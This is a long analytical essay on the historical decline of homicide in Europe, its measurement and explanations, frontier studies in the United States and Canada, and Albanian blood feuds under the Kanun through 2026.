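Iranian and Taliban courts let a victim's heirs decide whether a murderer dies. European states eventually took that decision away from families and claimed what Weber called a monopoly of legitimate force. Hobbes expected people to be safer under a power that could punish everyone. Historians have tested his prediction by counting killings in old records, and many conclude that homicide in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the mid-twentieth century. They disagree about how far to trust the medieval figures and how much states contributed to the decline.

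### Estimating a medieval homicide rate

In 1278 royal judges in London reviewed every killing since their last visit twenty-five years earlier, and their clerks recorded 145. In a typical case, Symonet Spinelli quarrelled with Geoffrey Bereman, left, and came back the same day with a servant. The two men quarrelled again, and Spinelli killed Bereman. Two of the 145 killings followed games of chess. The total works out to nearly six killings a year, or about 15 per 100,000 people if London had about 40,000 inhabitants.

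*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) collects about 390 estimates of this kind from more than ninety publications. They come mainly from three sorts of record. Reports by coroners and other officials who examined bodies list victims, whether or not anyone knew the killer. Court records, which supply most of the estimates, list people who stood trial. Some German cities also listed people they had banished for homicide, often after the killer had fled. National statistics replace these local records in the nineteenth century, or in the mid-eighteenth in Sweden.

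The table gives some of Eisner's averages, in homicides per 100,000 people a year. An asterisk marks an average based on fewer than five estimates, and a dash means he had none.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
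| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3* | – |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The fall had begun in England and the Low Countries by the sixteenth century, although its starting point in England is unknown because of a long gap in the records. In Stockholm and two other towns of the Swedish kingdom, rates of 30 to 60 were still normal around 1600. They fell steeply from about 1620, and by 1754 the national rate was 1.3. The decline came last in Italy, where rates dropped sharply only after the mid-nineteenth century. In the early 1880s the district of Palermo still had a rate of 45, compared with less than 4 in the district of Milan. By the 1950s the differences between western European countries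 had almost disappeared. Homicide was then at its lowest known level, and it rose again until the early 1990s.

### Nobles, taverns and honour

Medieval nobles were at least as violent as other people. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, they made up about 4 percent of the population and 4 percent of recorded offenders for murder, but 22 percent for assault and 20 percent for rape. In Sardinia in the late eighteenth century, where vendettas and banditry were still common, nobles killed at about the same rate as everyone else, 37 per 100,000 a year. The upper classes in northern Europe seem to have given up fighting much earlier. The historian Pieter Spierenburg found that wealthy churchgoers in Amsterdam renounced violence after 1620, while poorer men kept fighting with knives. Eisner infers from such studies that elites withdrew from violence more sharply than other groups, but he admits that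 the studies are few and scattered.

The evidence about victims is somewhat better. Women were about 7 percent of homicide victims from the thirteenth to the sixteenth century, when the overall rate was roughly 30 per 100,000 inhabitants, and 27 percent in the eighteenth century, when the rate was roughly 3. The rate for women therefore fell by some 60 percent, from about 2 to 0.8, while the rate for men fell by more than 90 percent, from about 28 to 2.2. Killings within the family were about 5 percent of English homicides in the thirteenth century and 55 percent in the 1850s and 1860s.

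Most of the killings that disappeared had been fights between men who knew each other. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45 percent of ninety recorded homicides happened in or just outside taverns. Many of these fights were about honour. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher called Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher to death for calling the Oechens villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter. Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and went on living a respectable life.

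### The attack on the figures

In *Hard numbers?* (2021), Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues re-examined the database Eisner had shared with them, which had grown to more than 800 estimates. They concluded that nobody has yet proved a decline in violence since the late Middle Ages.

The first objection is that the records count different things. Until 1734, Swedish law classed fatal accidents and unintended deaths from assault as manslaughter, so part of the later fall in Stockholm's recorded homicides came from a narrower definition. Amsterdam's inspection records after 1666 describe the wounds on a body but not how the person got them, so Spierenburg had to judge which deaths were homicides. Some records list victims and others list suspects, and one killing can have several suspects. Eisner himself had warned that the apparent drop in Germany after 1400 probably reflects a change from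 banishment lists to trial records.

The records also have long gaps, and historians have tended to deal with them in ways that raise the estimated medieval rates. One historian, working from six years of Oxford coroners' records from the 1340s, left out the first and last years, which contained fewer killings, and calculated a rate of 110 from the other four. Other scholars repeated this figure without mentioning how he had reached it. A second historian dropped every year in which Nuremberg's banishment records contained no killing, and arrived at rates of 20 to 65. Many of those years had entries for other crimes, so clerks were evidently still keeping records. When Schwerhoff and colleagues put such years back, the average fell to 7.5, compared with Eisner's figure of 20 for Nuremberg. Eisner's database also lacks several low estimates from sixteenth-century Finland and northern Sweden,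 including one below 1 for the Åland Islands.

Population figures are just as uncertain, because there were no modern censuses. For thirteenth-century England, one historian multiplied the number of household heads in the Domesday Book, a survey from the 1080s, by 5 to include families and servants, then by 2.5 for later growth. For Augsburg, the database assumes 17,000 inhabitants from 1338 to 1399, although plague struck the city in 1349 and may have killed a third of them. An older study gave Hertfordshire about 12,000 people in the late sixteenth century, but demographers now estimate 58,000. With the newer figures, the county's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century falls from 17.4 to 3.6. In very small towns, a few deaths can change the rate greatly. Vadstena in Sweden reached a rate of 120 when it had about 400 residents, which amounts to one killing every two years.

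Even when the counts of killings and inhabitants are both correct, they may cover different populations. Nuremberg banished a man in 1392 for stabbing a woman who died in Bamberg, more than 50 kilometres away. Large cities drew boatmen, soldiers and traders, who could kill or die there without being residents. Cities also kept better records than villages and therefore dominate the database, although more than 95 percent of people in Sweden and Finland lived in the countryside. Young men commit most violence everywhere, and historians seldom know how many lived in a medieval town. Eisner weights all these estimates equally in his graphs.

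Eisner had answered some of these objections in 2003, arguing that random errors in hundreds of estimates should largely cancel out, and that an error of 50 or 60 percent hardly matters when the fall is tenfold or more. He also thought that early court records understated the number of killings. In Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a trial, so the records would have hidden part of the decline as courts became more efficient. The sociologist Wolfgang Knöbl later added that critics must explain why the errors should all exaggerate the fall. Throwing out years with few killings is one such explanation.

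Schwerhoff had raised similar objections against Spierenburg in 2002. According to Schwerhoff, Spierenburg's brief and ironic reply avoided their substance. Eisner's series is still in use. Our World in Data's *Homicide rate per 100,000 population* (2024, updated August 2026) takes all its pre-1950 figures from a version he published in 2014.

Officials in Cologne listed violent deaths inside the city walls. Schwerhoff and colleagues consider these the most robust figures for Germany, although they rate the records of Kent, Amsterdam and Stockholm more highly. Cologne's rate was about 11 in 1468–1481, 13 in 1574–1582 and 8 in 1699–1718. Germany and Switzerland averaged 1.2 in the late twentieth century, so homicide fell roughly tenfold, but mostly after 1700. The critics accept that violence declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in Stockholm, Amsterdam, Frankfurt and parts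 of England. The steep drop before 1600 in Eisner's averages is much less secure. The corrected population figures also make England's fall since 1600 look smaller, at least in Hertfordshire and Sussex.

Better medical care could also have reduced homicide without making anyone less violent. In seventeenth-century Castile, about 37 percent of victims died immediately and another third within a day. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half died within a day. Modern doctors could probably save most of those who lived longer than a day, so medicine might have halved the homicide rate. But most researchers think medicine did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, when rates in England and Scandinavia were already below 2 per 100,000. Its main effect on the homicide figures was probably to hide part of the rise in violence after the 1950s.

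### Courts and police

If courts and police caused the fall in homicide, it should have followed their arrival and come first where states were strongest. The timing fits in parts of the continent. Late medieval courts there often treated killings in anger or in defence of honour leniently and let the killer settle with the victim's family. During the sixteenth century, judges and princes increasingly punished such killings as crimes. In Nivelles, in the Low Countries, the change came in the 1520s, and in Germany private settlements had become unusual by 1600. Homicide in Amsterdam and Brussels roughly halved over the sixteenth century. Between 1614 and 1634, Sweden set up courts of appeal that reviewed death sentences from the lower courts, and homicide there began to fall around the same time.

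England does not fit well with the theory that homicide fell because states monopolized violence. Its kings had made every killing a felony by the thirteenth century, yet Eisner's estimates for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries still average 23 homicides per 100,000 people a year. Heavily policed places also weren't the first to become peaceful. Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants and remained very violent, while homicide fell earlier in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government, and in England, which had few soldiers and a small bureaucracy.

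Some historians therefore stress trust in the state more than its power to coerce. Peter Blastenbrei, who studied sixteenth-century Rome, suggested that northern Europeans gradually came to accept the state as legitimate, while Italians were deeply alienated from their authorities. Randolph Roth found a similar pattern among the colonists of New England. Their homicide rate was over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637, then 7 to 9 for four decades, and about 1 by the end of the eighteenth century. The fall coincided with growing solidarity among the colonists, but not with stronger courts or better policing.

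Trust would help explain why similar courts had different effects, since a court can replace revenge only if people take their quarrels to it. But nobody surveyed trust in the seventeenth century, and historians partly infer it from the same peaceful behaviour they want to explain.

### Self-control, religion, schooling and individualism

The sociologist Norbert Elias proposed a broader theory in *The Civilizing Process*, which he wrote in the 1930s, long before anyone had compiled these homicide rates. He argued that as kings monopolised force, nobles who had lived by fighting had to compete for favour at court, where manners and foresight mattered more than strength. Trade also made each person depend on more people, which rewarded those who planned ahead and kept their tempers. Over generations this self-restraint became habitual and spread from the court to other classes.

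The theory predicts that elites should have become peaceful first and that quarrels in public should have declined most. Eisner's evidence broadly fits both predictions. The early fall in homicide in England and the Netherlands, where trade was growing, also fits the theory. But Elias considered absolute monarchy decisive, and neither country became peaceful under an absolute king. The theory also has difficulty explaining the industrial towns of northern England and Scotland, where the historian Peter King found that homicide rose in the early nineteenth century while trade and manufacturing were expanding rapidly.

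Elias also attributed violence to a lack of self-control, which does not fully explain the many killings that followed rules of honour. Even a calm man had a reason to fight if his neighbours would despise him for ignoring an insult. Once they stopped caring, he could ignore it without losing their respect. In northern Europe, insults began to cause less alarm from about the mid-seventeenth century, possibly because courts offered better protection, because values changed, or both.

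Religious discipline is another possible explanation for the decline. Protestant preachers demanded sobriety, a sense of duty and constant examination of conscience, and churches increasingly supervised private life. If this mattered most, homicide should have fallen first in Protestant regions, soon after the Reformation. England, the Dutch cities and Sweden roughly fit this pattern, and historians of Sweden have linked the fall after 1630 to Lutheran teaching about sin and human dignity. However, homicide also fell early in Catholic Brussels, from about 20 in the fifteenth century to 4 or 5 in the seventeenth. The Catholic Church ran its own campaign of religious discipline, which could explain the decline in Brussels but makes Italy's late decline harder to explain.

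In an earlier paper, *Modernization, Self-Control and Lethal Violence* (2001), Eisner also pointed to the early growth of schools, particularly in northern Europe, and to the discipline of work in manufacturing. If these reduced violence, northern Europe should have become peaceful before the south, and literate, industrial regions before rural ones. Nineteenth-century data fit this well, since homicide was highest around the edges of Europe, where more people were illiterate and lived in the countryside. But these regions were also poorer, so the pattern can't show that schools reduced homicide.

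Émile Durkheim argued before Elias that violence declines as people become less tied to their groups. A man with a sacred duty to avenge his kin must react to an injury to any of them, while a more independent man can ignore it. This predicts that killings between men over honour and family should decline most, and that they should last longest where kin obligations stayed strong, as in Sardinia. The theory explains the timing of the decline less well, because it is hard to say when a society became individualistic. Eisner counts art that aimed at uniqueness as one sign of individualism. By that measure, Renaissance Italy should have become peaceful early, but it did not.

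None of these explanations fits every region, and they are hard to separate because courts, churches, schools and markets often grew in the same places at the same time. Eisner acknowledges that scholars mostly devised or adapted the explanations after seeing the trend. A better test would compare otherwise similar places that came under state control at different times.

### Gold before government

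*The Wild West is Wild* (Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier, 2017) compares discoveries of gold, silver and other minerals in the United States before and after formal institutions arrived. A miner with a valuable claim and no sheriff had to defend it himself, and a reputation for violence could keep rivals away. He had less need of that reputation where the state was already present.

The researchers mapped about 17,500 mineral discoveries and classed each one as pre-statehood if its location did not belong at the time to a colony or to a county within a state. Of the 3,108 counties in the contiguous United States, 849 had minerals and 217 had at least one pre-statehood discovery. The design assumes that the government did not expand to reach minerals, and the presence of minerals explains less than 1 percent of the variation in when counties were organised.

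Couttenier and colleagues had nineteenth-century homicide data from only 63 counties. The average yearly rate was 24 per 100,000 in counties with pre-statehood discoveries, 10 in counties with only later discoveries, and 7 in counties with none. In a year with a new discovery, homicide rose by 22 per 100,000 more in the first group than in other mining counties. In those other counties it fell by an estimated 14, which is not statistically significant. Together, these estimates imply a rise of only about 8 per 100,000 in the first group, or a third of its average rate, rather than the spike of almost 100 percent that Couttenier and colleagues describe.

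This part of the study is weak because only five counties had discoveries before statehood, three of them in California. The data also begin after government arrived, so they include no killings from the lawless period.

Across the whole country, counties with more pre-statehood discoveries had higher rates of murder and assault in 2000, while later discoveries made no consistent difference. The result held in comparisons of only mining counties, or only mining counties and their neighbours, and after allowing for income, education and geography. It did not extend to property or drug crime. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between counties) in pre-statehood discoveries raised violent crime by about 4 percent of a standard deviation, compared with about 5 percent for income and education.

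Parents may have taught their children to stand up for themselves with force, and those children may have taught their own. Violent early settlers may also have shaped the courts that followed. A 2013 draft of *The Wild West is Wild* attributes part of the persistence of violence to poor judicial institutions. Bérard's summary of the study, *Once upon a time in the Wild West*, concludes that a state is proved to help only where it arrives before violence becomes the norm. But Italy eventually became peaceful after centuries of private violence, so the late arrival of a state does not make violence permanent.

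### The Mounties and the hockey players

On the Canadian prairies, the North-West Mounted Police built forts before most settlers arrived. In *Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015), the economist Pascual Restrepo compares communities by their distance from these forts. In 2014, those at least 62 miles (100 kilometres) away had 45 percent more homicides per person and 55 percent more violent crime than closer communities. The difference remained after he adjusted for population size and urbanisation, even though the police had long since reached the whole region.

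No homicide statistics exist for the years of settlement, so Restrepo looked in the 1911 census for signs that men had died early. Settlements far from the forts had more widows than widowers. He considers homicide the most likely cause, but dangerous work could also have killed more men in remote places.

To separate people's habits from the places where they lived, Restrepo examined 737 prairie-born players in the National Hockey League between 1980 and 2007. Those born far from the old forts received about 1.4 penalty minutes a game, compared with about 1.0 for those born nearer. The gap persisted between players on the same team and in the same position, who faced the same rules and referees. Rough play is much less serious than killing, but the comparison supports the idea that people keep following a local code of retaliation after they move away. Restrepo also found that players often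 relied on this code less as they gained experience in the league.

In the abstract of the working paper *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies*, Restrepo (2015) writes that an early police presence displaced violent customs that immigrants had brought with them. This means that enforcement can make people less vindictive as well as deter them from violence.

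The police did not choose the sites of their forts at random, so places near them may have differed in other ways from the start. *Forging a Frontier* (Fanning, 2012) examines how the Mounted Police helped to create communities on the prairies as well as enforce the law. Some of the later peace may have come from that community work.

### Violence by the state

Homicide rates, including those in Eisner's series, exclude executions and deaths in war. The governments that suppressed private fighting in early modern Europe also built professional armies and hanged more killers. Homicide in western Europe was at its lowest known level around 1950, only five years after the Second World War ended. The series can therefore show that Europeans killed each other less often in private quarrels, but not that violence as a whole declined.

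Peace within one group can also accompany violence against another. Roth linked falling homicide in New England to Protestant and racial solidarity, which grew partly through war against the region's Native inhabitants. His homicide rates cover only colonists of European descent.

The Mounted Police had a similar double role. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, they combined military, police and judicial functions and enforced an illegal pass system that restricted Indigenous people's movement. Ennab (2010), in *Rupturing the Myth of the Peaceful Western Canadian Frontier*, disputes the idea that the police brought peaceful colonisation. Restrepo's comparison of settlements measures how safe settlers and their descendants were from one another, but leaves out what Indigenous people suffered from the police who protected those settlers.

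When a state forbids revenge, people its courts won't help are especially exposed, because the state can punish them for avenging themselves. They may keep using their own institutions to settle disputes. MacLeod and Rollason (1997), in *‘Restrain the Lawless Savages’*, studied Native defendants in the criminal courts of Canada's North-West Territories between 1878 and 1885. Native people were suffering severe hardship as they tried to adapt to farming, yet apart from livestock theft their recorded crime rates were less than a fifth of those of whites. Canadian officials introduced criminal law among them cautiously, and Native ways of settling disputes continued alongside the new courts.

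## Albania: blood feud before, under and after a strong state

Unlike settlers on the American and Canadian frontiers, who had to manage without a state until one arrived, Albanians had a very strong state for almost half a century and then lost much of it. The communist government nearly stopped feuding, but after it fell, people in the north began killing again in the name of the old customary law. Much of the evidence comes from two reports, CGRS's *Blood Feuds in contemporary Albania* (2017), from the Belgian asylum office, and the UK Home Office's *Report of a fact-finding mission* (2023). Both governments handle Albanian asylum claims and sent officials to interview police, judges, priests, teachers and mediators.

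### The rules of the Kanun

The Kanun is the customary law of the Albanian highlands. Under Ottoman rule, which lasted until 1912, central courts hardly reached the northern mountains. Councils of elders there applied unwritten rules on marriage, property, debt, hospitality and killing. Several regions had their own Kanun. The best known is named after Lekë Dukagjini, a fifteenth-century nobleman. The folklorist Shtjefën Gjeçov collected its rules, which were first published as a book in 1933.

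A killing created a debt of blood between two families. The victim's closest male relative was supposed to kill in return, and his household lost its honour if nobody did. Luigj Mila, who heads the Justice and Peace Commission in the northern city of Shkodër, told the Belgian researchers that the Kanun allowed revenge but did not require it. He said it allowed a killing only to avenge an earlier killing, to avenge a guest, or to punish a man who had taken one's wife. A family could not avenge a relative who had died while stealing or doing something else immoral.

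Under the oldest form of the rule, only the killer could be killed in revenge. A later form in Gjeçov's book extended this to every male in his household, even a baby in the cradle, and for the first 24 hours to close male relatives living elsewhere. Women and priests were exempt. Albanians today usually say boys were too, although the written text does not clearly protect them. An avenger could not enter his enemy's house, so a man who stayed at home was safe.

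The victim's family could also grant a truce, called *besa*, during which the killer and his relatives could move about freely. The first truce usually lasted 24 hours and allowed the killer to attend his victim's funeral. The village could then ask for 30 more days. A wound counted as half a killing, and the attacker could pay half the price. To end a feud for good, the killer's friends, a priest or the village elders asked the victim's family to forgive him. If the family agreed, guarantors pledged that he would pay, and they took him to the victim's house to share a meal.

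The Kanun therefore had a limit on revenge, a price list and a procedure for making peace. But as among the Ifugao, a revenge killing did not automatically settle the first death. If nobody arranged a reconciliation, a feud could in principle go on until one family had no men left.

### Suppression under communism

Albania adopted a national criminal code in 1928, but northerners kept using the Kanun alongside it. The communists, who ruled from 1944 to 1990, treated a revenge killing as aggravated murder, punishable by death. Special commissions exiled families with unresolved conflicts, and the government sometimes sent the two sides to different parts of the country. Officials also locked the texts of the Kanun in an archive.

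Albanian police officials told the British mission that nobody had reported a feud killing between 1967 and 1987, and that all murders had averaged about twenty a year. A dictatorship has good reason to publish low figures, but everyone the Belgian researchers interviewed, including critics of the Albanian authorities, agreed that the regime had effectively repressed feuding.

The communists did this without winning people's trust. Mila said the regime had taught people to see enemies everywhere and to rely on themselves for protection. The sociologist Tonin Gjuraj thought some families had hidden old grievances and revived them later. On the Canadian prairies, early policing seems to have made settlers' descendants less violent long afterwards. But in northern Albania, two generations of much harsher enforcement stopped the killings, and many people still believed that a family must avenge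 its dead.

### Land, guns and distrust of courts

The communist government had abolished almost all private property. When its successors began returning land to private owners in the 1990s, few people had reliable documents of ownership. Highlanders, who had not been free to move under communism, came down and settled on land around Shkodër without permission. Mila said that nearly all the feuds that began after communism concerned property. The mayor of Fushë-Arrëz, a northern town, recalled killings over water ditches.

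Many Albanians had sold their homes to invest in pyramid schemes, which collapsed in 1997. In the riots that followed, about 2,000 people died, the government fell, and looters took hundreds of thousands of weapons from state stores. The police counted 45 feud killings in 1998 and 41 in each of the next two years. Their list starts in 1998, so it can't show how much of this violence came from the collapse and how much had begun earlier in the decade.

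A family that expects a killer to bribe his way to a short sentence has less reason to leave his punishment to a court. The Albanian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, described a boy whose father was murdered when the boy was very young. The court gave the murderer only four years in prison, which did not satisfy the boy's family. At seventeen the boy killed the murderer's brother. His grandparents' generation expected him to take revenge. Custom spared minors, and he believed that the other family would kill him once he turned eighteen, so he also had a reason to act before then.

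Families also keep their feuds away from the courts. In 2013 and 2014 prosecutors visited 200 families in the Shkodër district who were in conflict over a murder and asked who was threatening them. Of these families, 175 refused to say. An appeal judge said that defendants try to pass off a feud killing as an ordinary murder. According to the journalist Mentor Kikia, some families have a minor pose as the killer, hoping for a lighter sentence. Others wait for the real killer to leave prison. The courts therefore depend on evidence from people who may want to punish the killer themselves, much as Pakistani courts depend on relatives who may forgive an honour killing.

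### Families confined at home

Because an avenger may not enter a house, men who owe blood often stay indoors for years. The victim's family needs to do very little to keep them there. Prosecutors said that a relative of the victim may just tell someone close to the other family "you owe it to me". A judge and a church worker in the north said that people seldom repeat the threat, because once is enough. When investigators ask confined men who has threatened them, some reply that nobody has and that they are only following tradition.

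Women usually have to support these families. Liljana Luani, a teacher who has worked with them for more than twenty years, described a couple with two children who received 5,300 lek (about £39) a month in state aid. Few men can afford to stay inside all the time, so many risk going out to work. Some children miss years of school. One boy told Elona Prroj, a pastor in Shkodër, that there was no point in going because he was "living to kill or be killed".

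Prroj's own family went through the whole process. In 2005 her husband's uncle killed a man after an argument in a restaurant. Twenty-five men and boys in the family, including her four-year-old son, immediately went into hiding at home. Custom should have protected her husband, Dritan, because he was a pastor, but he stayed inside for four years. The couple then moved to England, returned after two months, and hoped the other family would forgive them. Prroj had read that avengers would not shoot a man who was with his wife or children, so she tried to go everywhere with him. In 2010 the dead man's brother found Dritan alone outside his church and killed him, wounding two passers-by. The killer was 21 and had been 16 when his brother died.

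A week earlier, Dritan had asked his brother to forgive the other family if they killed him. His relatives announced at the funeral that the feud was over, and the other 24 men could go out again. The two families never spoke. Under the Kanun, the second death balanced the first, but the feud ended only because Dritan's family chose not to retaliate.

### What happens to the rules without the elders

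Dritan Prroj's killer broke the rule that protects clergy. In another well-known case, a gunman killed a young girl and her grandfather in 2012. Rasim Gjoka, who has mediated in Albanian conflicts since the 1990s, said that families can no longer tell whom the other side will target, and that it may even be a woman. Local prosecutors said that when a killer's close relatives have emigrated, avengers may target more distant ones.

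In Shkodër, a prosecutor reported a rise in murders by hired killers, and police described a suspected feud killing by a masked man. Traditionally, an avenger made his act known because his family regained its honour only if others knew of it. This also helped the two sides keep track of the killings and let mediators know whom to approach. A masked, hired killer removes these advantages. If the victim's relatives don't know who sent him, they may retaliate against the wrong family.

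Criminal groups have adapted the custom to their own business. Global Initiative's *Blood feuds in Albania exploited by criminal groups* describes a war between two gangs in Shkodër. The leaders of the first gang killed an important member of the second. The second gang's leaders couldn't find the men responsible, so they killed the father and uncle of one of them. That man now regards the killings as a blood feud and wants to kill relatives of the second gang's leaders, and he may continue even if the gangs make peace. Under the Kanun, the family of a gangster who died committing a crime would have had no claim to revenge. Gangs generally avoid recruiting men from feuding families, and they hesitate to attack powerful northern families because a feud would be bad for business.

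The rules that limited revenge depended on village elders and neighbours who could shame a family for breaking them. Many of these villages emptied after 1990, and their inhabitants moved to suburbs where they lived among strangers. A young man there could still learn from his grandparents that honour required him to kill, but if he chose the wrong victim, few people around him had the standing to object. The duty to take revenge survived better than the limits because a family could teach it without a community to enforce the rules.

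Kikia thought that fewer people would have died in the 1990s if Albanians had followed the Kanun to the letter. This is plausible, but nobody counted how often the highlanders of earlier centuries broke their own rules. In 2012 a British immigration tribunal found no proof that a distinct "modern blood feud" existed, since dominant clans had always been able to kill pre-emptively under the Kanun. Some of the contrast between orderly old feuds and disorderly new ones may come from comparing the Kanun's rules with how people behaved in the 1990s.

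### How many families and how many deaths

Published counts of feuding families vary widely. The table combines figures from the Belgian report, Global Initiative, the Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024) and ACQJ's *The "orders" of the Canon of Lek Dukagjin are still applied*, an Albanian news report. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Source of the count | Families in feud | Families confined |
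|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors, Shkodër district only, 2014 | 200 | 25 |
| Justice and Peace, 2005–2015 | – | 138 |
| Ombudsman, 2015 | – | 60 |
| Committee of Nationwide Reconciliation, 2016 | – | 398 |
| State police, 2017 | – | 60 |
| Survey by a Shkodër charity, 2018 | 591 | 37 |
| Albanian government, 2021 | – | 75 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The Home Office note lists the charity's 591 families beside the government's 75, but the 591 are all the families in a feud, while the 75 are only those confined at home. The charity found 37 confined families, fewer than the police did. Its figure of 591 matches the result of a door-to-door survey of six counties that Luani conducted with police help, so it probably comes from that survey. The ombudsman's office got its figure of 60 from the police, so that number does not independently confirm the police figure.

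The police figures are also inconsistent. In 2017 the national directorate counted 60 confined families nationwide, while the regional directorate in Shkodër listed 68 in that region alone. The regional official explained that some of these families had moved away.

The state has reasons to report low numbers. A senior official in the prosecutor's office said feuds were a priority because Albania wants to join the European Union and because of the many asylum claims abroad. Luani said that when she began her work, officials refused to believe the problem existed because they feared it would stain the country's reputation. Families also hide feuds from the police, which lowers the official figures even when officers are honest.

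Campaign groups have the opposite incentive. A representative of the ombudsman accused some of inflating their numbers to raise money. Families hoping for asylum would also pay for proof that they were in danger, and in 2014 police arrested the head of one reconciliation association and two other people over false certificates that sold for €4,000. The Committee of Nationwide Reconciliation, which published the highest count in the table, issued such letters too. The British tribunal called the committee and its chairman, Gjin Marku, "wholly unreliable". But Marku said in Tirana Times' *Revenge murders down by 50%* that revenge killings had halved in three years, and he gave the police some of the credit. This claim deserves more weight because it went against his interest, although his figures may have been no more reliable than usual.

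Counts of feud killings depend on whether officials call a death *gjakmarrja* (blood feud) or *hakmarrja* (revenge). Two of the Belgians' interviewees said Albanians call a murder a blood feud in the north and ordinary revenge in the south. The next table compares the police count with one by Operazione Colomba, an Italian Catholic organisation that worked with feuding families until 2020 and searched press reports for signs of a feud.

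| Year | Police | Operazione Colomba |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 | 7 |
| 2014 | 4 | 4 |
| 2015 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 1 | 6 |
| 2018 | 1 | 5 |
| 2019 | 0 | 5 |

Prosecutors' records are closer to the higher series. Prosecutors registered five cases of murder for blood feud in 2017 and seven in 2020, while the police counted one killing in each of those years. But only one of the 2017 cases led to a conviction, and only one of the 2020 cases had reached court, where the defendant was acquitted. There were probably a handful of feud killings a year in this period.

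One much larger figure is hard to believe. Global Initiative repeats a claim from a 2008 newspaper article that feuds killed at least 9,500 people between 1991 and 2008. The police recorded 209 feud killings from 1998 to 2008. Even if they missed nine out of ten, the claim would require more than 1,000 feud deaths a year between 1991 and 1997, in a country of about three million people.

### Recent killings

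More recent figures conflict in the same way. ACQJ reports that northern police directorates recorded fewer than 30 feud-related cases in ten years, including four murders in Shkodër. Justice and Peace, which surveys confined families every ten years, was preparing a new survey for January 2025 and thought the number might have risen.

Three killings in the north in the summer of 2026 may have been connected to feuds. In June someone shot Valter Lleshi, 45, in his car in the district of Mirditë. He had been a suspect in the 2020 murder of a taxi driver whose cousins' family was feuding with the Reçi family, according to Albanian Daily News' *45-Year-Old Man Found Shot Dead* (2026). In July a gunman killed Aleksandër Koçeku in Shkodër. A relative said in *Atentati në Shkodër/ Flet i afërmi i viktimës* (2026) that Koçeku had known he was in danger from an old conflict, and that the authorities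 had known about it too.

In September Viktor Bardhi, 65, was found shot dead in his car in Mirditë. Albanian Daily News' *65-Year-Old Man Shot Dead in Northern Albania, Police Investigate Possible Blood Feud* (2026) reports that investigators were looking at a decades-old feud between his family and the Reçi family. His brother Martin had been killed in 2023, shortly after leaving prison, and another relative survived an attack in January 2025.

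The police had not confirmed a motive for Bardhi's killing. But if all three deaths were feud killings, they would exceed the police total for any full year from 2015 to 2021. In 2022 police officials predicted that feud killings would disappear within ten years, but at least in Mirditë, the old quarrels do not seem to be ending on their own.

### Special penalties

In 2013 Albania made blood-feud murder a separate crime, punishable by at least thirty years or life in prison. It also introduced prison terms of up to three years for threats that force someone to stay at home and for inciting a feud. Police and prosecutors credit the law with reducing the killings.

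The timing supports them only in part. The police count had already fallen from 45 in 1998 to five in 2005, eight years before the law. It fell further after the law, from an average of about four a year in 2008–2013 to about one a year in 2015–2022. But a heavier penalty for feud killings also gives defendants a reason to deny that there was a feud. A Shkodër prosecutor said that defence lawyers do this, and that the last case there under the new article was in 2014. Some of the recent fall may therefore reflect a change in how killings are labelled. Judges, officials and campaigners also pointed out that emigration had reduced the number of feuding families in the country.

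The law against threats has had little effect in court. Prosecutors opened 37 cases under it between 2013 and 2016, and courts convicted seven people. Prosecutors have no case if a man refuses to say who threatened him, and there may be no recent threat to prove.

### Court reform

In a 2016 survey, two-thirds of Albanians said they trusted the police, but two-thirds were dissatisfied with the courts. Several people told the Belgian researchers that judges took bribes to reduce sentences. The government has since vetted judges and prosecutors and removed many of them. This should eventually make verdicts more trustworthy, but the ombudsman's office said the loss of staff had slowed cases. A plan to close about half of the 23 courts would also leave some northerners further from a judge.

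Reform matters for peacemaking as well as punishment. Nearly everyone the Belgians interviewed agreed that families are more willing to reconcile after the killer is fairly sentenced. Because the state has punished him, the victim's relatives can forgive his family without appearing to let the killing go unpunished.

### Mediators today

Courts can't make a victim's family declare a feud over, even if they punish the killer. Prosecutors from four northern districts said they preferred to stay out of reconciliation because the elders "can do it better". The police in Shkodër also stayed out, because families and mediators often follow the Kanun, and a family may agree to peace only if the killer goes unpunished, which the state can't accept.

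Modern mediators have less authority than village elders had. Gjoka said his colleagues no longer press families to decide, though they still use elders and the *besa* when these help. His organisation handled ten to fifteen cases a year between 1997 and 2002 and settled most, but by 2017 it was managing two or three a year at most. He found old conflicts easier to settle because the families were still in contact, whereas families in new ones often refused to talk.

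Pride is another obstacle, because reconciliation is a public act. Some families decide privately not to take revenge but never tell the other side, whose men may go on hiding from a danger that has passed. When families agree to reconcile, a priest may lead the ceremony, as in 2013, when two families shook hands at a special mass in Fushë-Arrëz. Mila once arranged a settlement in which the victim's family refused money but accepted help building a house. Other families paid associations €30,000 to €50,000 to settle their feuds, and most people the Belgians asked said such associations usually kept the money.

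Even a sincere agreement may not last. The Helsinki Committee said younger men sometimes claim that a reconciliation bound only their elders. It once refused to support a prisoner's request to move to the same prison as a man from the opposing family, although he said they had signed an agreement. Like the Nuer leopard-skin chief, an Albanian mediator cannot use force to uphold a settlement. He also lacks the chief's ritual power, and often the kind of close-knit community that wanted peace among the Nuer.

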